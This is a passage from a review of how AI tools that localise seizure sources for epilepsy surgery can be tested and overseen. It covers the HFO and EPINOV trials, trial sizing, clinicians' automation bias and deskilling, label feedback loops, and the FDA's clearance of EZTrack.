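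Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that following the detector strictly would have enlarged many operations without benefit to the patient. They suggest that a team whose plan leaves flagged tissue behind should reconsider the plan, and extend it only if other evidence also implicates that tissue. This is a sensible use of a weak marker, but nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow this advice cure more patients.

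The paper describes its analysis as prospective, but all the patients had surgery before 2022, so the protocol's term, "pseudo-prospective", fits better. The centres also selected patients with a single focus that the surgeon had removed completely, which leaves out many of the difficult cases. Staff had to pick out the sleep recordings and exclude bad channels before the detector could run. The protocol called for at least 255 patients from nine centres, but the study ended with 160 from eight, so its estimates are less precise than intended.

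### Silent runs and comparisons of readers

Trained classifiers are further behind in prospective testing. All 15 studies in the review by Bangash and colleagues were retrospective, and so were the tests of FREEZ, DREChanNet and EpiiSLM. Some hospitals may be running classifiers silently without having published the results.

In a silent run on the invented patient, the software would process the previous night's recording each morning and store its list with a timestamp. The conference, without seeing the list, would write down its plan to remove the hippocampus and amygdala. A researcher would then compare the two and note that the tool also flagged O3. If the software failed because the patient slept badly or the hospital's file format had changed, the researcher would record that too. Failures matter because a tool that is right in 80% of its lists, but produces a list in time for only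 70 of every 100 patients, gives a correct and usable answer for only 56.

Results on timing, failures and disagreements could come within months. Results on accuracy take much longer, because each patient needs at least a year of follow-up and only some will have surgery. At the Montreal hospital's rate of ten testable patients in eight years, a silent run at one hospital is unlikely to include enough patients to show how accurate a tool is.

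The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the tool's hidden output points to a place the team has missed. Showing the team the output might help the patient. But the run is meant to measure the tool's accuracy in new patients, which is still unknown, and each time staff reveal an output, they remove that patient from the measurement.

Studies that compare readers' plans with and without the tool are quicker because they can use past patients, but readers will revise some plans on a second look even with no new information. The epileptologists in the San Francisco experiment did not closely match their own earlier marks. A fair study therefore has a control group of readers plan twice without the tool, and attributes to the tool only the changes beyond the number made by that group.

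Such a study also can't show whether a changed plan would have worked, because the patient has already had a different operation. The nearest substitute is to check whether the tool changes plans in the right direction. In patients whom surgery cured, readers who see the output should not widen the plan beyond the actual resection. In patients whose seizures returned, they should more often pick out tissue that the surgeon left behind. Picking out that tissue would be promising, but it wouldn't prove that removing it would have helped.

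Veeva's *Added value of automated electrical source localization* describes a registered study of Epilog PreOp, software that estimates the source of seizures from EEG. The study is designed to enrol 30 patients with no lesion on MRI and use the software on all of them. Without a comparison group, it can measure how often the software adds something to the evaluation but not whether patients benefit. With only 30 patients, even that frequency would be imprecise. If the team changed its plan for six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from 8% to 39%.

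### The HFO trial

High-frequency oscillations have been tested in a randomised trial, and the result is a clear warning to developers of localisation tools. Retrospective studies had suggested that oscillations mark epileptogenic tissue more specifically than spikes do, and that patients with fast ripples remaining after surgery tend to have more seizures. In a meta-analysis of 11 studies, surgeons had removed slightly more of the oscillating tissue from patients who became seizure-free than from those who did not.

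In *Intraoperative electrocorticography using high-frequency oscillations or spikes to tailor epilepsy surgery*, Zweiphenning, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2022) tested whether a surgeon could rely on oscillations instead of spikes. They enrolled 78 children and adults at the university hospital in Utrecht between October 2014 and January 2020. Most had a lesion on MRI, and the trial excluded anyone who had already had long-term intracranial recording, such as SEEG. During the operation, the surgeon laid electrodes on the exposed brain, the anaesthetist paused the sedative, and the team recorded for a few minutes in each position. The team then used the recordings to adjust the planned resection.

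On the day before surgery, patients were randomly assigned to two groups of 39. In one group, a clinical neurophysiologist read the spikes. In the other, two researchers read the oscillations by eye on a separate computer, without seeing the spikes. In both groups, the team also acted on rhythmic runs of spikes that resemble the start of a seizure. The trial therefore tested a marker and a way of using it during surgery, not a trained classifier or an automatic detector, because none could run during an operation when the trial began.

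The trial was designed to show that guidance by oscillations was non-inferior to guidance by spikes, meaning that the rate of seizure freedom after one year would be less than 10 percentage points lower. To show this, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference had to lie above −10 percentage points.

| Patients | Seizure-free, oscillations | Seizure-free, spikes | Difference in points (90% interval) | Difference after adjustment for pathology |
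|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 of 39 (67%) | 35 of 39 (90%) | −23.5 (−39.1 to −7.9) | −7.9 (−20.7 to 4.9) |
| Temporal lobe | 16 of 24 (67%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | −25.5 (−45.1 to −6.0) | −12.5 (−31.0 to 5.9) |
| Extratemporal | 10 of 15 (67%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | −20.3 (−46.0 to 5.4) | 5.8 (−7.7 to 19.5) |

Oscillations failed the test overall and in both kinds of epilepsy. The interval lies entirely below zero for the whole group and for temporal lobe patients, which suggests that spikes were better.

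However, the oscillation group was harder to treat. After surgery, pathologists found tissue associated with a poor prognosis in 14 of its patients, compared with five in the spike group. The researchers had planned in advance to check for such imbalances. Adjusting for this one reduced the overall difference to 7.9 points and left the result inconclusive. In extratemporal patients, oscillations then met the criterion, since the lower limit of −7.7 is above −10, but that result comes from 30 patients and depends on the adjustment.

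Adjusting for pathology may also overcorrect. A pathologist can examine only what the surgeon removed, so a resection in the wrong place is more likely to yield scar tissue or nothing abnormal. Eight patients in the oscillation group had one of those two findings, against two in the spike group. If following the oscillations led some surgeons away from the source, the adjustment would hide part of the harm. But misplaced resections can't explain the whole imbalance in pathology, because five patients in the oscillation group and one in the spike group had growths from tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease they had before anyone chose how to guide the operation.

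Zweiphenning and colleagues offer other explanations. Journals may have published mainly the favourable retrospective studies, and the link between removing oscillations and becoming seizure-free may not be causal. Equipment in the operating theatre, including the microscope and the heating blanket, added noise that obscured oscillations more than spikes. The healthy hippocampus also produces oscillations, which could explain why the result looked worst in temporal lobe epilepsy. The spike group did unusually well for this kind of surgery, perhaps because patients in trials often do. They conclude that oscillations "are not ready for clinical interpretation", particularly in the temporal lobe.

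Guidance changed fewer operations than the researchers had expected. The team changed the surgical plan in 16 patients in the oscillation group and 12 in the spike group. In another 18 patients, the surgeon left tissue that the recording had flagged, because it served an important function or was too far from the planned site. With so few changed plans, the choice of marker alone probably did not cause all nine extra failures in the oscillation group.

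The trial was small because its designers optimistically assumed that 65% of patients would become seizure-free with spikes and 80% with oscillations, which requires only 39 patients per group. If the two methods had been equally good, at 65% each, a trial with the same margin and power would have needed about 280 per group. A developer who plans a trial using the accuracy from retrospective studies also risks making it too small.

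### EPINOV

The largest trial of a computed localisation method is EPINOV, a French trial that randomised patients to have surgery planned with or without the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a simulated brain used to estimate where seizures start. Its coordinator, Fabrice Bartolomei, said in a French newspaper for doctors that the trial aimed to find out how the virtual brain changes the surgical decision (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le cerveau virtuel pour optimiser la chirurgie des épilepsies résistantes*).

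According to trials.co's copy of the registry entry, *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018), the trial was to enrol 356 people aged 12 to 65 who were in hospital for SEEG. It is open-label, so patients and doctors know who is in which group. The primary outcome is Engel class I after 12 months, without a disabling side effect.

Recruitment began in June 2019. By November 2023, according to the Institute of Systems Neuroscience's *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023), 12 French centres had enrolled all 356 patients and the team had produced 166 virtual-brain reports. Equal groups would have 178 patients each, so around a dozen patients assigned to the virtual brain may never have had a report. A good trial analyses every patient in their assigned group, so those patients would count as though their teams had received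 a report. This makes any benefit look slightly smaller but reflects what would happen in a hospital.

The investigators do not seem to have published a comparison of the two groups by early December 2026, though public statements about the trial can suggest otherwise. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for digital neuroscience, held a session on EPINOV at its summit in December 2025. The programme, EBRAINS's *Epinov trial*, listed preliminary clinical results. The later account, EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, describes two case studies but gives no outcome figures for either group. In one case, the model indicated that a smaller resection could have stopped the patient's seizures.

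That case is an example of the software's output, a simulated prediction about an operation that nobody performed, in a patient whom the presenters chose. Even a real cure after surgery guided by the virtual brain would by itself be weak evidence that the software helped, since roughly half of such patients are cured without it. Only the difference in cure rates between the randomised groups can separate the software's contribution from everything else that affects the result.

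According to the same account, the trial's evaluation phase was expected to finish in late 2026, after which the data would be analysed in Marseille. The registry entry had listed December 2024 as the expected date for completing collection of the primary outcome. A favourable result would apply to the research prototype. Jean-Marc Ferrier, head of VB-Tech, which is developing the product, told the summit that the commercial version would need further clinical investigation before hospitals could use it.

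### How many patients a trial needs

The formula for comparing two proportions, used earlier for subgroups, also gives the size of a trial. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial needs roughly these numbers:

| Seizure-free without the tool | Seizure-free with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | 390 |
| 50% | 65% | 170 |
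| 50% | 70% | 93 |

For the second row, the average of the two proportions is 0.55, and the formula gives:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.1² ≈ 387

With 178 patients per group, EPINOV can detect an improvement in seizure freedom of about 15 percentage points. If the virtual brain raises seizure freedom from 50% to 60%, which would be a major advance, the trial has about a 47% chance of detecting the improvement. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore be weak evidence against the method, and it would be wrong to report it as a failure.

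Fifteen points is a large gain to expect from a localisation tool. At the rate Abdallah and colleagues estimated, a tool that helped only by leading surgeons to remove more of the SOZ would have to add about 40% of the SOZ to the average resection to achieve it. A tool could do better by finding sources that clinicians had missed, but nobody knows how often that happens.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 178 patients per group and cure rates around 50%, a difference has to reach about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 5 points, any significant result in the tool's favour would be at least double the true gain.

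A trial of 780 patients would need many hospitals. EPINOV took about four years to enrol 356 patients at 12 centres, and at that pace the same centres would need around nine years to enrol 780. Patients' preferences also slow recruitment. In Utrecht, 78 of 174 eligible people took part, and 13 of those who refused were worried that the resection would be too small.

A trial needs more patients if it enrols them before the team has decided whether to operate, as EPINOV did by enrolling people during SEEG. Suppose only half of them go on to surgery, and nobody else becomes seizure-free. A rise in the seizure-freedom rate from 50% to 60% among those who have surgery is then a rise from 25% to 30% among everyone enrolled, and detecting it takes about 1,250 patients per group. Analysing only the patients who had surgery could bias the result, because the tool may have influenced who they were.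 If its output persuaded teams to turn down the hardest cases, the remaining patients would do better even if the tool had not improved any operation.

### What to measure, and who should know

Seizure freedom after a year is the usual endpoint, but trials define it differently. The Utrecht researchers counted patients who still had brief sensations as seizure-free (Engel classes Ia and Ib), because such sensations are hard to tell from harmless ones. EPINOV counts all of class I as seizure-free. The eight-centre study required no seizures at all and at least two years of follow-up. Seizures return in some patients over time, so a gain at one year may shrink later, which a one-year trial can't detect.

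A tool that flags too much tissue could lead to larger operations, which might free more patients from seizures but impair their memory or movement. EPINOV's primary outcome accounts for this by not counting a patient who is seizure-free but disabled by the operation as a success. If a tool let surgeons remove less tissue and cure the same number of patients, as in the case EBRAINS described, a trial that counted only cures would find no difference. Researchers would also need to measure the size of the resection and test memory and language before and after surgery. Researchers in Utrecht planned to do both, but the change in memory consolidation was missing for 42 of the 78 patients and the resection volume for 23.

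The surgeon has to know what the tool advises, but a trial can hide the group assignment from the patient and from the clinician who records the seizures. The Utrecht team did this, and kept reports that would reveal the group out of the hospital's clinical system until the study ended. EPINOV's registry entry lists no masking. Seizure counts depend on what patients notice and report, and a patient who knows that a model of their own brain guided the surgery may be more inclined to dismiss an odd sensation. Clinicians also have to judge whether a side effect is disabling. Assessors who don't know the groups could still grade the records, which would remove some of this bias.

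Clinicians who treat patients in both groups can also apply what they learn from the tool to control patients. A surgeon who has seen several virtual-brain reports highlight the orbitofrontal cortex may examine it more carefully in the next control patient. Results in the control group would then improve, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Assigning whole hospitals to one method or the other prevents this but requires more patients, because results within a hospital tend to be similar.

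### Patients whose plan the tool does not change

In Utrecht, recording during the operation led the team to adapt the plan in 28 of 78 patients. Suppose a localisation tool changes the plan in 30% of patients and raises seizure freedom in that group from 50% to 70%. If the tool makes no difference to the other patients, the overall rate rises only from 50% to 56%, and a trial would need about 1,080 patients per group to detect the increase.

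A more efficient trial would randomise only the patients for whom the tool disagrees with the team. The team first writes down its plan without seeing the tool's output. Software then compares the plan with the tool's list, using a fixed rule such as "at least two flagged contacts more than 10 mm outside the planned resection". Patients whose plan agrees with the list have the planned operation, and the rest are randomised to have the list either shown to the team or withheld. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes 93 patients per group, or 186 disagreements, so the trial would need to enrol about 620 patients.

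This design would miss any benefit from agreement, such as when a conference goes ahead with a doubtful operation because the tool's output supports it. It also depends on teams acting on the list. If they kept to their original plan in half of the disagreements, the gain would fall to 10 points, and the trial would need about 390 patients per group, which would mean screening about 2,600.

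## How could clinicians come to rely on the tool too much?

The trial designs above lose power if teams ignore the tool's list. Teams can also give the list more weight than its accuracy justifies.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its failure to flag something, despite evidence against it. In the invented patient, the team would act on a wrong flag if the tool flagged O3 and the surgeon removed healthy orbitofrontal tissue without other evidence for removing it. The team can also overlook tissue because the tool did not flag it. A1 scored only 0.40, so a team that looks only at the flagged contacts might spare the amygdala, even though clinicians saw her seizures begin there.

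Deskilling is a slower harm. A neurophysiologist who has read recordings with the tool's map for several years may become worse at reading them without it, even if the map is always right. This would matter when the software fails, and also in routine use, because the same person is supposed to catch the tool's errors.

### A conference that starts with the map

Suppose the invented patient's seizures start in the insula, where she has no electrode. Two findings give reason for doubt before the case conference. Her MRI is normal, and in three of her five recorded seizures she complained of a tight throat several seconds before anything changed at the hippocampal contacts. A tight throat is typical of seizures in the insula, and the delay suggests that these seizures began somewhere without a contact. The neurologist who noticed this plans to propose another electrode.

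The meeting opens with the tool's map on the screen, showing H1 and H2 in bright red with scores of 0.95 and 0.90. The text under the map describes the hippocampus as the core of the epileptogenic zone, in agreement with the clinicians' seizure onset zone. The surgeon says it looks clear. The neurologist mentions the patient's throat symptoms, a colleague answers that the seizure probably spread early, and the discussion moves on to how much of the hippocampus to spare. The patient's seizures return four months after the operation.

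Nobody on the team was obviously careless, but with the map already on the screen, they stopped asking where the seizures started and asked whether there was any reason not to remove the hippocampus. The insula was blank on the map because there were no electrode contacts there, but the team took the blank to mean that nothing was wrong there.

The team may also have counted its own evidence twice. Suppose the chance of a hippocampal source is 60% based on the seizures and scans alone, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the map were independent evidence, and four times as likely to look like this if the hippocampus is the source as if it is not, the odds would rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. But if the software received the clinicians' SOZ as an input, as EpiiSLM does, and mostly repeated it, the chance is still about 60%.

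The clinicians might have made the same mistake without the software, since their own marks already pointed to the hippocampus. In many similar patients the map would be right, and the extra electrode would only add a risk of bleeding. The weight the map deserves depends on how well the tool has performed in patients like this one, and EpiiSLM has no test results in insular epilepsy.

### Experiments with wrong advice

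Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which epileptologists localise seizures with both correct and incorrect advice from a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses, but none of the nine main studies it covers concerns epilepsy.

The closest evidence comes from diagnosing epilepsy rather than locating the tissue that causes it. *EpiScreen* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to tell from clinical notes whether a patient has epilepsy or psychogenic seizures, which look similar but have no epileptic activity behind them. Two resident neurologists working together were right in 79.3% of 300 cases without the model, and in 88.0% when they could see its answer and the sentences that had influenced it most. Two senior neurologists went from 81.7% to 89.3%. The model alone was wrong in 57 cases and the senior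 pair, with its help, in only 32, so the pair must have correctly overruled it at least 25 times. Some of the gain may come from judging the same cases twice.

There is stronger evidence from radiology that wrong advice does harm. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten grades were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The gap between the two figures in each group includes the help from right advice as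 well as the harm from wrong advice.

Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, but this objection carries less weight for localisation tools. When Ho and colleagues tested EpiiSLM in Brno without training it on Brno data, on average more than two in five of the contacts it flagged were wrong, even with near misses counted as correct. A tool can also easily do well at first. If it is right in 70% of patients, it has about a one in three chance of being right in all of the first three.

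Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the effects of missing AI marks as well as wrong ones. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system's marks. On the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 mammograms that it wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The unaided round always came first, so a general tendency to call fewer mammograms suspicious in the second round could have contributed to both changes.

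In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, researchers advise developers to put avoiding missed cancers first, because readers may dismiss false marks. Ho and colleagues made the opposite choice for EpiiSLM and set its cut-offs to keep false positives low. That is reasonable if the team treats the tool's list as a few places worth discussing, but dangerous if it assumes that every contact left off the list has been ruled out.

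Clinicians may also keep their own reading of a case but change how they manage the patient because of the tool. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents saw wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Similarly, a neurophysiologist might leave the SOZ marks unchanged while the surgical conference widens the resection because of the tool's output. A study that measured only the marks would miss this harm.

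These effects also occur outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received drugs they didn't need. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A confident senior colleague could therefore have misled the invented conference just as badly.

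### Experiments in which assistance helped

Randomised trials show that AI assistance can improve detection. In the Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with the same specificity. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marks possible polyps raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports a smaller experiment in which 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at the real lesions.

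A tool can help on average even if its errors mislead people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave an answer, saw the AI's heatmap and decision, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, the threshold is about 42%. This calculation gives equal weight to gaining and losing a correct answer, which would be inappropriate if a wrong answer led a surgeon to remove healthy brain.

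AI assistance has helped less with open-ended reasoning. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians working through written cases, the median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that assistance helps most when the reader can quickly check a mark against the image. That explanation is untested, but if it is right, a case conference would be more like the GPT-4 trial than like mammography, because a surgeon has no quick way to check a flagged contact.

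### From a quick reading to a slow team decision

In the study by Taib and colleagues, reading a mammogram took about half a minute. An epilepsy team has days or weeks, several specialists and many kinds of evidence, so it has more chances to notice if the tool has flagged the wrong tissue.

Discussion between readers does not always catch errors made with AI support. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested pairs of radiologists who reached consensus through discussion on 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. AI support lowered sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised specificity from 67% to 86%. With AI, the pairs missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. The total number of correct decisions still rose, from 562 to 610. The researchers had set the AI to behave as it would in ordinary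 screening, where cancer is rare, which may have made readers too cautious about calling cancer in this sample.

Discussion helps most when people have formed their views separately. If each of four specialists has a 40% chance of missing a problem with the plan, and their judgements are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 2.6%. If all four start from the same map and make the same mistake because of it, that chance could be close to 40%.

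An epilepsy team also learns slowly from its mistakes. The result of an operation takes at least a year to become clear, and a failure may be due to the tool, the electrode placement, the surgery or a second seizure source. So a team could rely on a poor tool for years without noticing.

### Losing skill through disuse

Concern about deskilling grew after a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Four Polish endoscopy centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

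In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again.

| Endoscopists | Measure | Before the software | With the software | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
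| Poland, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. The results of their trial are also compatible with a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. For experienced endoscopists, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

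Spotting a polyp on a moving image is a different skill from tracing a seizure across 100 contacts, so we can't predict from either study what would happen to epileptologists. Ho and colleagues hope that recording one night of sleep could replace the long wait for seizures. That would create a risk specific to epilepsy, because trainees would see far fewer seizures recorded from inside the brain and get less of the practice they need to judge whether the tool is right.

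### Why feeling confident is a poor safeguard

Clinicians may not feel less confident when their evidence is weaker. In the electrode-density experiment by Chinedu-Eneh and colleagues, the zones that epileptologists outlined differed significantly between denser and sparser recordings, but their confidence, rated on a five-point scale, did not. The epileptologists could not see the electrodes, and a heatmap drawn from fewer contacts looks just as complete, so they could not easily tell that anything was missing. In a hospital they would know where the electrodes were. The experiment also included only ten seizures, so it could have missed a modest difference in confidence.

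Readers did rate their confidence almost 0.9 points lower when they thought a seizure started in several places, so confidence may depend on how simple the picture looks. EpiiSLM's spatial rules drop isolated contacts and keep clusters, which simplifies the picture in every patient, including those whose epilepsy is complex.

AI advice can also raise clinicians' confidence without making them re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their answers after seeing AI output. When they had changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

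### Written reasons that nobody has tested

Along with its list, EpiiSLM produces a report that scores every contact and explains in prose how the high-scoring contacts match or fail to match the SOZ and the MRI lesion. Ho and colleagues write that this reasoning can serve as a basis for discussions about surgery, but they did not formally evaluate it because current ways of evaluating it depend on costly and noisy expert assessment.

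The written reasons can't explain how the scores arose, which is the most important part of the result, because the language model that writes them receives the scores and the clinical information but not the recordings. It can point out that H1 scored 0.95 and lies in the seizure onset zone (SOZ), but it can't identify what in the signal produced that score. If the score is wrong, the model may still write a fluent paragraph about it.

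Sánchez argues that explanations constructed after a prediction can increase clinicians' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and rates the evidence for this as suggestive. A randomised trial in the same review is consistent with this argument. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Some harm remained despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

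Researchers could test whether EpiiSLM's written reasons help epileptologists catch wrong answers, rather than asking experts to grade the prose. They could give epileptologists past cases with a list of contacts, make some of the lists deliberately wrong, and attach written reasons to a random half of the lists. Useful reasons should lead epileptologists to reject wrong lists more often. If epileptologists reject wrong lists less often when reasons are attached, the hospital should turn the reasons off.

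### When the tool shapes its own training labels

Over-reliance can also corrupt the data that developers use to improve the tool. In the operation described earlier, the surgeon cured the invented patient without removing the tissue at O3, so the tool's flag there was clearly a false alarm. The tool's PPV against the removed tissue was 60%.

Now suppose the surgeon sees the list first and removes the tissue at O3 as well. The patient still becomes seizure-free, because only the tissue at H1 and H2 had to be removed. The PPV is now 80%, although the tool has not changed and the tissue at O3 was healthy. A developer who trains on removed tissue, as Nejedly and colleagues did, would label O3 epileptogenic, and the next version would be more likely to flag similar contacts. EpiiSLM's rules would exclude O3 from the normal examples, so the model would lose a contact that could have corrected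 it.

If her seizures had returned, EpiiSLM would not have been corrected either. It takes its labels only from patients in Engel class I, so an operation that failed because the team followed the tool would supply recordings but no labels. EpiiSLM also learns from clinicians' SOZ marks, which can be biased toward the tool's map if clinicians draw them after seeing it.

Nobody seems to have measured this loop in epilepsy surgery. The Montreal operations took place between 2010 and 2017, before EpiiSLM existed, so the tool can't have influenced their labels. The problem would begin when developers first retrained it on patients whose surgeons had used it. To limit the problem, a hospital would have to store the SOZ marks and the plan from before anyone saw the output, and record which contacts the surgeon removed because of the tool. Developers could then leave those contacts out of training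 and testing.

### Safeguards in the conference

Reading the evidence before seeing the tool's output is the best supported safeguard, but only a partial one. The X-ray readers described above committed to an answer first, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The figures don't show whether seeing the AI's advice first would have lowered it more.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This outperformed conventional double reading. Because the AI could add a case for discussion but not remove one, a low score could not reassure anyone. An epilepsy team could copy this rule by letting the tool's flags add sites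 to the agenda, but never removing a site because the tool didn't flag it. In the invented case, the neurologist's note about the insula would have been on the agenda before the map appeared.

There is less evidence for recording disagreements. Sánchez cites an opinion article on medical ethics by Sokol, who recommends that clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected the system's advice, and that they give a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. Sánchez finds this consistent with the experiments and also proposes monitoring how often clinicians and the system disagree, though this is untested. The team may benefit indirectly, because a written record is the only way to find out, a year or more later, whether the tool or the clinicians were right when they differed.

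In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch proposes showing the probability of each output. A general warning may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. A probability for each contact is more specific than a warning, but it would have to be calibrated. EpiiSLM's scores are not calibrated, so showing only a score of 0.95 beside contact H1 could increase over-reliance.

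Software could also refuse to score recordings that differ too much from its training data, such as those from an unfamiliar electrode. Clinicians are unlikely to notice such problems unaided. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an editorial warning that even experienced radiologists, once used to a good system, might overlook a change in its performance after an update. Refusal seems untested as a way to reduce over-reliance, and it wouldn't have helped the invented patient, because her recordings were ordinary and the tool's mistake came from a gap in electrode coverage. The software should also show clearly when it has refused to score a recording, since a blank map could look like a normal one.

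The team needs to see the raw EEG, because a map alone gives them nothing to check it against. But radiologists always have the mammogram in front of them, and they still followed the AI's wrong advice. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers also moved their gaze slightly less often on cancers the AI had missed, from 0.47 fixations per second to 0.44. Showing the traces on a second screen will do little unless someone is assigned to read them before the map appears.

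## What do regulators require, and what must a hospital check for itself?

A hospital can easily mistake a regulator's permission to sell a localisation tool for proof that the tool finds the right tissue. In the United States, most software that helps doctors interpret tests reaches the market through the 510(k) route, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a similar device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new types of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the company must supply data showing that its product performs as well as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product for sale.

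For the highest-risk devices, such as implanted brain stimulators, the FDA instead requires premarket approval, and the company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. A 510(k) clearance is weaker evidence of safety and effectiveness, and how much weaker depends on the predicate device.

### EZTrack

On 22 December 2020 the FDA cleared EZTrack, which scores contacts by neural fragility. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it as source localisation software. The predicate, the existing device to which EZTrack was compared, was Persyst 14, a program for reviewing EEG. According to the clearance documents, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the FDA had cleared Persyst 14 to mark possible seizures and spikes and plot trends in scalp recordings. The maker of Persyst 14 had not assessed its spike detector on intracranial recordings. EZTrack accepts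 scalp, surface-grid and SEEG recordings. EZTrack's maker argued that both programs turn EEG into numbers for a trained reader and that neither makes a diagnosis.

Persyst 14 isn't designed to find the tissue that causes seizures, so being equivalent to it is no evidence that EZTrack can find that tissue. That evidence has to come from the one clinical study in the company's summary, which covered 91 past patients aged 3 to 65, with 462 recorded seizures. Surgery had succeeded in 44 patients, who were seizure-free six to 12 months later, and failed in 47. For each patient, the company calculated how strongly fragility supported the SOZ that clinicians had marked. This support was higher in the successful group, with a p-value of 0.02 and an effect size of 0.627.

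An effect size of 0.627 means that the two groups' averages differed by 0.627 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a random successful patient scores above a random failed one is

AUC = Φ(0.627 / √2) = 0.67

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With groups of this size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.77. This AUC compares patients, and no AUC for contacts can be worked out from it.

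The study therefore supports only the claim that the contacts clinicians mark tend to look more fragile in patients whom surgery then helps. The summary gives no sensitivity, specificity or PPV and sets no minimum accuracy for the software, so the study doesn't show how many high-fragility contacts are epileptogenic. It also doesn't show that teams plan better with the map, because the company didn't compare readers with and without it. All the patients had invasive monitoring, so the study provides no evidence about scalp recordings, which the clearance also covers. The patient counts match those of the 2021 study by Adam Li and colleagues described earlier. The paper and the clearance probably rest on the same patients, so a hospital shouldn't count them as two confirmations.

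The labelling is consistent with this evidence. Under its cleared indications, EZTrack "does not provide any diagnostic conclusion about the patient's condition", and physicians should interpret its output alongside the original EEG, imaging and other tests. Li and Myers (2020) wrote in an earlier *User Manual*, dated four months before the FDA received the application, that the localisation information may be used in neurosurgical planning, together with other data. The cleared indications omit neurosurgical planning and refer only to aiding the evaluation of patients. American doctors may use a cleared device for other purposes, but a surgeon who uses EZTrack's map to decide the edge of a resection is relying on evidence that the FDA did not review.

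### A better reference standard, with fewer numbers

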